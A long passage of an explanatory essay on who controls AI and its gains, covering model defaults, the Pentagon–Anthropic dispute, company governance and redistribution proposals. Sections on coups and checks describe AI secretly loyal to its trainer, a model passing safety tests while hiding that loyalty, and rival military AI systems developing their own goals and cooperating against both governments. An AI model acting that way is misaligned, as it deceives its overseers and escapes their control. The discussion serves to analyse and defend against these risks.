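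Both companies say they want their models to be balanced on contested political questions. Even if they are sincere, they must choose which questions count as contested, which sources count as reliable, and how readily a model tells a worried user to see a doctor. For a model with a billion users, a small change to one of these defaults could have large effects.

Suppose a tenth of those users ask about their savings in a given year, and the developer changes its principles so that the model mentions index funds before bank deposits. If 3 per cent of the people who ask act differently as a result, that is

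1,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3,000,000 people

If 3 million users each move $2,000 because an AI system's default advice has changed, $6 billion moves from bank accounts to the stock market. The new advice might well be good, and no user would see anything odd in their own conversation.

The 2025 persuasion study shows how much later training can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which seem to have differed only in their later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. It also made a smaller share of accurate claims, by 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI may not have intended either change.

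A developer has imperfect control over its model, and customers limit how it can use that control. People can choose a model that suits them, so a developer whose model lectured users about politics would probably lose many of them to a rival. A change at one company also reaches only that company's users. But customers can react only to what they notice, and they are much more likely to notice a lecture than a change in which of two sensible investments the model lists first.

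Publishing the principles makes changes easier to catch. Outsiders can read the new version, ask the old and new models the same thousand questions, and compare the answers. A change the developer made only in training would be harder to find, because outsiders wouldn't know which questions to ask.

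## Could governments keep AI companies in check, and who would check the governments?

Governments are the obvious check on a company whose models advise a billion people, because they write the laws and have police and soldiers to enforce them. But AI could do the work of those police and soldiers, and of many of the officials and taxpayers governments rely on. A government that no longer needed these people's cooperation could be harder to restrain than any company.

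### Why rulers have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they can't function without citizens' labor, taxes and military service. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to offer schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt.

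AI could weaken several checks on governments at once. If governments got their revenue from taxing AI profits instead of wages, they would lose less of it when schools got worse. If machines did the policing, there would be no officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might stop most protests before they began. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, people might need their own AI to find out what their rights were.

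This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would automate to keep up with rival states, save money, and avoid factions and bribery among officials. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the result might even look like good government, with less crime and better services. Elections would continue, but citizens would have little leverage if they wanted something their rulers didn't.

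Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) similarly argues that people could keep their constitution and their vote and still lose most of their influence. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written rules alone could restrain people with power. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies might adapt to AI, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments. Drago and Laine argue that AGI would give governments and companies an income that doesn't depend on ordinary people, and so less reason to invest in them.

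Voting may protect people more than these arguments imply. Retired people pay little tax on wages and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset them, because they vote in large numbers. But an election removes a president only if officials count the votes honestly and the police and army obey the winner. If machines that obeyed the sitting president did all of those jobs, he could lose the election and stay in office.

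### Is AI income like oil income?

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues see these states as a preview of what could happen if governments relied on revenue from AI instead of taxes on people's work. In rentier states, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend its oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

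The evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they didn't generally become more authoritarian as they came to depend more on resources. Many oil states may have had bad governments before anyone found oil, which could explain why they tend to be less democratic.

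Norway had been a democracy for decades when drillers found its first large oil field in 1969. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund, aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana had been independent for a year when geologists found diamonds there in 1967, and it has held regular elections ever since. So a democracy, even a young one, can survive this kind of income, though both countries are unusual.

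AI could reduce governments' dependence on people much more than oil has. Norway can pay police officers, judges and tax inspectors with oil money, but it still needs people to do those jobs. The Saudi royal family still needs thousands of people to protect it and run the country. Oil states therefore offer some evidence about governments that need fewer taxpayers, but there is none about governments that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers, because no such government has ever existed.

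An oil state also usually owns its oil, whereas the American government would have to get its AI income from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which gives those companies some bargaining power.

### What a state can do to a company

| Power | What it does to an AI company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| License | Stops it training or selling a model without permission | Officials must be able to judge the model |
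| Tax | Takes part of its profit | Profits may be small, or move abroad |
| Break up | Divides its businesses between new owners | Court cases take years |
| Requisition | Puts the state's orders ahead of other customers' | The law may not cover what the state wants |
| Nationalise | Replaces its owners and managers | It usually takes a new law and a lot of money |
| Cut off chips or power | Stops it training and running models | Its customers lose the service too |

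Breaking up AI companies would probably take too long. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and AT&T did not give up its local networks until 1984. AI could change radically in that time. Splitting an AI company would also be unusual because both halves could keep a full copy of the model. They would become competitors almost immediately if each got enough chips and staff.

Courts can also stop a government from seizing companies. President Truman tried to take over American steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't given him the power.

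Governments can use a legal power as a threat even when it doesn't clearly apply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president direct companies to supply the military in an emergency. In November 2026, Pentagon leaders discussed using it as leverage to make the chip company Nvidia reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The law offers no clear way to install a chief executive, but one official said the government could have used it to force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which might have cut its profit. The sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon denies the conversations took place. Huang got his job back, and Trump said he had personally persuaded the board.

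### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test so far of a government's power over an AI company began early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The label allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their military work.

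The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising the government. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought its motives were irrelevant, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

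The majority was worried about Anthropic's control over the model, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivering it. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

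Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In November, the government urged the court to refuse.

The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to use it in the war with Iran even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. By November its technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war. So the Pentagon could do without Anthropic, but not immediately, and it helped that several developers sell similar models. If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, giving up Claude might have meant fighting with much worse AI. Anthropic, which went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, could also do without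 the Pentagon's business.

It's hard to say which side should have won. Anthropic's conditions would have protected Americans from surveillance by their own government. But nobody elected Anthropic, and another company with the same control over a model could block military decisions that voters support.

### Buying influence

Companies can also try to choose the politicians who will regulate them. In the 2026 midterm elections, a funding network called Leading the Future spent at least $54 million to support light regulation. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Its rival Public First, partly funded by Amodei, spent more than $63 million to support stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave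 millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, as did ten of Public First's 17. These results are poor evidence that the spending helped them win, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

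Their most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, was a candidate. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and money has less effect when voters already care about an issue.

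A company that benefits from the current rules needs far fewer allies than the people who want to change them, because blocking a law takes much less influence than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to proceed, so 41 senators can stop one, and the president can veto a bill that Congress passes. However, funding a politician doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

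Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees objected. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. OpenAI still needs those employees, but a company that had replaced most of its staff with AI could ignore such objections.

Companies can also threaten to leave. A company could copy a model to another country in an afternoon, but it couldn't move a data centre that quickly, and governments can restrict exports of the chips needed to build another one. Today's leading American developers would therefore find it hard to escape American law. A small country with no developers or chip factories has much less power over a company that serves it from abroad. If it bans the company's model, its hospitals and businesses may suffer more than the company does.

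### When the state takes control

Nationalising the leading developers would end their independence, but it could leave power even more concentrated. If three companies became one national project, one system would replace three, and a single president would have the authority that three chief executives had shared. One reader of Cotra's essay on company power commented that partial or full nationalisation was a much more likely danger than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide the models' values and who could use them.

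A government can also gain influence over companies without taking them over. The US government owns stakes in 40 companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) calls these stakes "bids for control". In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. When asked about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Intel stake came with no board seat, so it gives the government little formal control, but a company has good reason to please a shareholder that also regulates it and buys its products.

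Trump has also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Its job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Clayton therefore both runs that effort and oversees the spy agencies, which could gain a great deal from powerful AI.

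In the extreme case, a small group could use AI to take over a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how company executives, military officers or heads of state might do this. An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader and include nobody who might refuse to help. AI that appeared to serve the public might secretly serve whoever had trained it. A few people might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain abilities that nobody else could match.

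The risk of a coup is highest if a single AI project is far ahead, but it remains when there are several. AI wouldn't have to escape human control, since perfectly obedient AI could be the most useful kind for a coup. Davidson and his co-authors describe AI far more capable than today's, and much of the danger arises only once armies and ministries rely on it. There is no past case to test their argument on. Coups have been rare in established democracies, but that is only partly reassuring, because one likely reason is that too many people would refuse to take part, and obedient AI could replace them.

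### Which checks might work?

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of delivering AI with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of the army's AI is compromised. With four suppliers that each provide a quarter of it and fail independently, the chance that all of it is compromised falls to

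0.05⁴ = 0.00000625

or 1 in 160,000. But the chance that at least one supplier's AI is compromised rises to

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

or 18.5 per cent. Four suppliers are therefore much safer if the loyal three-quarters of the army can stop the rest. If a quarter of the army is enough for a coup, they make one more likely. That is a good reason to combine the policy with another of Forethought's recommendations, that no single person should command enough military AI to seize power.

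The suppliers' failures may not be independent, either. Cotra expects developers to train military AI in broadly similar ways. She worries that the American and Chinese armies' AI systems could both turn out to have goals of their own and cooperate against both governments.

Courts and legislatures would need capable AI too. If a ministry used AI to write thousands of pages of rules a week, judges and legislators without AI couldn't read them all, let alone find the illegal ones. They would also need independent advice about their systems, since a court that got its AI from the ministry might overlook the same problems the ministry did. Faster reading wouldn't remove every delay. Nine months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, the courts still hadn't settled it, mostly because hearings and appeals take time.

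Cotra's proposal that models should put the law above the company's orders would make a private takeover harder, but it would do less to restrain a government. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for a model it could use for all lawful purposes, and a model that obeyed the law would give it roughly that. The law would then be Americans' only protection from AI surveillance, and a government with a legislative majority could change it. Models would also need instructions for cases where the law is unclear. For example, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a model would have had to decide what to do while the question was unsettled.

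Her other proposal, that companies should have to sell any model they use internally, would be difficult to apply to a government project, because armies don't sell their best weapons to everyone who asks. Wide access also has dangers, and Ball warns against a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people. He prefers several centres of power that restrain each other, along with ways to trace an AI's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles are in some tension.

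Outside audits have the most support from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

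The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it. An auditor that depends on a company for future work has some reason to be lenient. The companies have promised to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). That will give the first indication of how seriously the companies take the accord.

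The accord also focuses on whether companies can control their models, and pays particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons. But a model could pass every safety test and still be secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Forethought wants auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models, their training data and the code that trained them. It also wants security that even senior executives can't bypass. These checks would need to be in place early, because a leader who already had loyal AI could remove many of them.

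### A close race leaves less time for safety

Cotra warns that keeping several developers level leaves each with less time for safety work. A developer that is 13 weeks ahead of its closest rival can spend eight more weeks testing a model and still be five weeks ahead. With a lead of only one week, the same tests would put it seven weeks behind. In an intelligence explosion, seven weeks could be enough for the rival to pull far ahead.

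Governments could require every developer to run the same tests, so that none falls behind by being careful. But an American rule can't bind Chinese developers, and competition with China is one of Trump's reasons for refusing to slow down.

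## Who would decide how the economic gains are used?

Unless the rules change, buyers, company boards and legislatures will make most of the decisions about how to use the economic gains from AI. Suppose, as before, that users pay $40 for every $100 worth of work AI does, and the developer keeps $8 after paying its suppliers. The users and their customers decide what to do with the $60 they save. If the whole $8 is taxable profit, the 21 per cent federal corporate tax takes $1.68, and Congress decides how to spend it. The developer's board can reinvest the remaining $6.32, pay it to shareholders or give it away. The other $32 of the users' payment goes to suppliers, whose boards and governments make similar choices.

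A share in a company is a right to part of its profit, but the board decides when to pay any of it out. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on Anthropic's prospectus "There Will Be No Dividends". Without dividends, shareholders can turn their stake into money only by selling it. Whoever holds the control rights decides what the company does with its profit.

### Who controls the leading developers

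| Developer | Who chooses the board | Their share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | 26% in October 2025, probably less now |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the seven founders can decide the other three | None for the trust, about 10% for the founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly 10% |

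Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but the investors got very little influence. A company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). That share carries no right to profit. Each founder has one vote on how to use it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so four founders who agree can outvote every other shareholder. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public investors' votes.

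The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. If they keep the pledge, they would give up most of their income from Anthropic but keep all their control, because they would still hold the special share. That share disappears only when fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but a board majority it had chosen normally could.

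The Trust therefore appears to be the most powerful body at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. They might do so through another class of stock, which NDTV Profit says gives employees votes on a few matters. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out shortly before the share offering. Trustees elect their own successors, so neither investors nor voters have a direct say in who serves.

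The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company that makes ChatGPT and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It holds these powers through special rights, regardless of the size of its stake. That stake has probably shrunk since October 2025, when Microsoft held about 27 per cent and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. OpenAI has since raised more money in a round that valued it at $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

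A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI on paper, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. When the current structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors had a vote on the company's board, and one of those seven was due to give it up within a year. If the company wanted to build data centres with money that the Foundation could spend on medical research, largely the same people would decide for both sides. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give the non-profit a veto over new models. The veto is a safety check and doesn't determine how OpenAI spends its profit.

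Legal control can also fail when people try to use it. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

Meta and Alphabet use an older method, in which founders own shares with ten votes each. According to the companies' 2025 proxy statements, Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of Meta's votes, and Page and Brin together have just over half of Alphabet's. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, through an organisation they control.

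### How far the money would go

World output is about $126 trillion this year, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. If everyone got an equal share of 1 per cent of output, each person would receive

$1,263 billion / 8.3 billion ≈ $152

a year. An American's share would be about 24 times as large if only Americans were included:

| Share of world output | Each person in the world | Each American, if only Americans share it |
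|---|---|---|
| 1% | $152 | $3,700 |
| 4% | $609 | $14,800 |
| 10% | $1,520 | $36,900 |

Most Americans would barely notice an extra $152, but it would matter a great deal to the roughly 800 million people who live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, especially since a dollar usually buys more in poor countries. Giving everyone in the world $152 would take about six times what rich countries' governments spent on foreign aid in 2024.

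These amounts assume that somebody collects the full 1, 4 or 10 per cent and hands all of it out. A 20 per cent tax on profits worth 1 per cent of world output would pay everyone about $30.

### The main proposals compared

Researchers and AI companies have suggested many ways to change the default. Some would change only who receives the money, while others would also change who decides how it is used.

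| Proposal | Who controls the money? | Could someone revoke it? | Would it reach other countries? | Would it weaken investment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges and company funds | Founders and directors | Usually, yes | If the donors choose | Hardly |
| Windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any enormous profit | Whoever the contract names | With difficulty, unless the parties agree | Yes, by design | Little, unless investors expect enormous profits |
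| Public wealth fund | The government or the fund's managers | A later legislature could | Rarely | Little if it buys shares, more if it takes them |
| Tax on capital | The legislature | Yes | Rarely | It depends on the design |
| Tax on compute or AI use | The legislature | Yes | Rarely | Yes, especially where margins are thin |
| Cash or compute dividend | Each recipient | Whoever pays for it could | Only if the payer includes them | It depends on what pays for it |
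| Collective bargaining over data | Organisations of contributors | When a contract ends | Yes, if foreigners can join | It raises costs, especially for newcomers |

### Promises from the companies

At the offer price of $83, the Anthropic founders' shares were worth about $141 billion. If they gave away 80 per cent, as pledged, they would donate about $113 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. The founders would choose the causes, and the people who might benefit usually can't enforce such a pledge in court.

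Anthropic has also committed 5 per cent of its shares to a fund of its own, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives AI's harm to workers as an example of a problem it could address. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together dedicate roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

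The announcement did not specify the baseline or whether each 50 per cent step is measured from the previous step or from the baseline. If Anthropic's value reached ten times the baseline, measuring from the previous step would give five steps, and the fund would grow to 15 per cent. Measuring from the baseline would give eighteen steps, and the fund would grow to 41 per cent. In both cases the board could decline to add anything.

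Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so until the fund sells or gives away shares, the company owns part of itself. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public. At $83 each, they would be worth about $70 billion, or $8.50 for each person in the world. The new owners would probably get votes, since the fund's non-voting shares generally become ordinary shares when they pass to an outsider. But ordinary shareholders together cannot have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes while the founders' share exists.

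A company could also bind itself before it knows whether it will be rich. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A developer would sign a contract to donate part of its profit if the profit ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Their illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax:

| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Fraction the company donates |
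|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The first threshold is about $126 billion this year. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $161 billion in 2022, which would have been just enough to owe a little under these terms. A developer with profits of 4 per cent of world output would owe

0.9% × 0.01 + 3% × 0.2 = 0.609%

of world output, or about $770 billion. That is $93 for each person in the world. If three developers split the same profit equally, less of it would fall into the 20 per cent bracket, and together they would owe only about $290 billion. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario of four giant companies with tiny margins, nobody would owe anything. The clause is therefore a form of insurance against one company capturing a large part of world income. It does nothing if the gains go to chip makers or landowners who never signed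 it.

Signing early costs a company little, because hardly any company expects to earn so much, and it may immediately win goodwill from employees and regulators. But once a company earns enough for the clause to apply, it has a very strong reason to escape it, for example by moving profits into a business that isn't a party to the contract.

OpenAI's history is a partial test of such promises. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and everything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. In October 2025 it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no limit on their value. The Foundation got its 26 per cent stake and a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

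Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote as chair of OpenAI's board that the non-profit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage, since the capped structure might never have paid the non-profit much. But in the extreme outcomes that the cap was meant for, its 26 per cent stake and warrant will probably be worth much less than all the returns above the cap. OpenAI replaced the capped structure after almost a year of talks with two attorneys general, so even a legally binding promise may not last if everyone with the power to enforce it accepts a replacement.

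### A public stake

A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies on behalf of citizens. OpenAI proposed one for Americans in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and suggested paying the returns directly to citizens. Mint reported that by June 2026 OpenAI and the Trump administration were also discussing a government stake in the company.

The government could buy shares in AI companies, accept them as a gift or take them as a tax. If it buys them at the market price, the public comes out ahead only if the companies do better than investors expect. Buying them would still be useful insurance for people whose wages AI might reduce, because the shares would probably do best in the scenarios where wages did worst.

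Altman suggested a tax in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If a fund received newly issued shares on those terms and kept them all, its stake after t years would be

1 − 1/1.025^t

or 22 per cent after ten years and 39 per cent after twenty. Altman wanted to distribute the proceeds, along with those of a similar tax on land. He estimated that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

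A fund with 39 per cent of the votes in every AI company would be the largest shareholder in many of them, and whoever appointed its managers could pressure all the competitors at once. Non-voting shares would avoid that, but they would give the public an income without any say in how the companies are run. Whether the shares carried votes would hardly matter at Anthropic, because the founders could outvote the fund.

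Alaska's experience gives some idea of how secure a public dividend is. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents an annual dividend from it since 1982. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 because the state was short of money, and the state supreme court upheld the cut a year later. Even so, the dividend has lasted for more than forty years.

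### Taxing wealth, tokens or chips

The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, calls for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He worries that a handful of owners could use AI to end democracy, and argues that taxing their fortunes would reduce their power. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, favour a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment, partly because people without wages couldn't afford what AI produces.

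A wealth tax may reduce a founder's fortune without reducing his control of the company. Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their ordinary shares to pay the tax and still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. Zuckerberg would gradually lose his majority of Meta's votes if he had to sell, because his votes come with the shares. Basu's argument is therefore stronger for Meta than for Anthropic, although a smaller fortune would leave any founder with less to spend on politics.

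The effect of a wealth tax on investment depends on how fast assets grow. An annual tax of 2 per cent takes 40 per cent of the return on an asset that earns 5 per cent, but less than 7 per cent of the return on one that earns 30 per cent. If AI makes capital much more profitable, a wealth tax would be easier for investors to bear, but it would also do less to stop their fortunes growing.

Amodei suggested a different tax in a May 2025 interview with Axios. Perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue AI companies earn from people using their models would go to the government for redistribution. He acknowledged that this wasn't in his own economic interest. The tax would raise $90 billion a year, or about $260 per American, if the wider industry's revenue reached the $3 trillion a year that he imagines.

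A tax on revenue does not depend on costs. A 3 per cent tax would take a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30 per cent margin, and three times the profit of one with a 1 per cent margin. The second company would have to raise its prices or close, so its customers would pay most of the tax.

Computing power may be easier to tax than wealth. The most advanced chips come from very few factories and sit in large buildings that are hard to hide. But a tax on it would fall equally on a university looking for new antibiotics and an advertiser writing slogans, and developers could build their next data centres wherever the tax was lowest.

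Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the right tax depends on how far automation has gone. As long as most of what the economy produces is for people, governments can make up for lost wage taxes by taxing consumption. If AI systems begin to use much of the output themselves, for instance to build ever more data centres, taxes on human consumption will miss a growing part of the economy. Governments would then need to tax AI capital directly, and they would have to choose between raising some revenue now and raising more by waiting.

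In *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025), Anthropic listed possible policies without endorsing them. The list included training grants for mild disruption. For faster change, it included taxes on tokens or computing power, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

### Cash or computing power

A government or fund that has the money could pay everyone the same amount and let each recipient decide how to use it. People sometimes worry that recipients would stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of residents with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A payment large enough to live on might have a bigger effect, but fewer people would worry about that if AI had already taken most jobs.

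In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone could receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. If people can sell it easily, most would be at least as well off with the same value in cash. A compute dividend might still be better insurance against AI becoming scarce and expensive, because a fixed amount of computing would then gain value while a fixed sum of money would buy less of it. But if the price of computing keeps falling, the same amount would soon be worth very little. Recipients would also depend on a data centre that its owner or a foreign government could switch off.

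### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues would rather change who gets paid in the first place. A single journalist who refuses to let AI developers use her articles has almost no effect on any model, so she has no bargaining power. If she and thousands of others gave one organisation the rights to their articles, it could negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting requirements with developers. Researchers could help by estimating how much a collection of data improves a model, which would give both sides a starting point for the price.

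Competition law makes collective bargaining difficult, because rival publishers that agree on a price may be forming an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to specify which joint ventures are allowed. For bargaining to work, producers would also have to stop developers from getting the same material free elsewhere. Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation could replace bargaining, since AI companies have a lot of political influence and regulators struggle to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because profiting from a free model can still take a lot of capital.

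A 2025 settlement gives some idea of what organised producers can win. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors had a strong position because a court could have awarded them far more for the piracy. The judge in the case had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use, so authors whose books Anthropic had bought had much weaker claims.

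Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue was running at roughly $108 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If data organisations won 5 per cent of that, they would have about $5.4 billion a year to distribute, which is $5,400 each if it is shared among a million professional writers and researchers, or $5.40 each among a billion internet users. Expensive data would also be harder for new developers to afford than for established ones, so bargaining could reduce the number of AI companies even as it made them share more of their revenue.

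### People in other countries

About 96 per cent of people live outside the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. They benefit from cheaper services, but they have no vote on American taxes and no claim on an American wealth fund.

Their governments have already tried to get a larger share of the tax on multinational companies. Under a plan that more than 130 countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the countries where a very large company's customers live would have gained the right to tax a quarter of its profit above a 10 per cent margin. If a company had sales of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion, those countries could have taxed $5 billion of the profit, raising $1 billion between them at a rate of 20 per cent. The plan needed American support, but Trump disowned it in January 2025.

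Any government with savings can buy shares without an international agreement. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology companies. Poor countries have much less to invest. For their citizens, a windfall clause or a large donation could be worth more than any plausible tax deal, but only if the people who manage the money decide to include these citizens.

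### The case for leaving the gains to owners and markets

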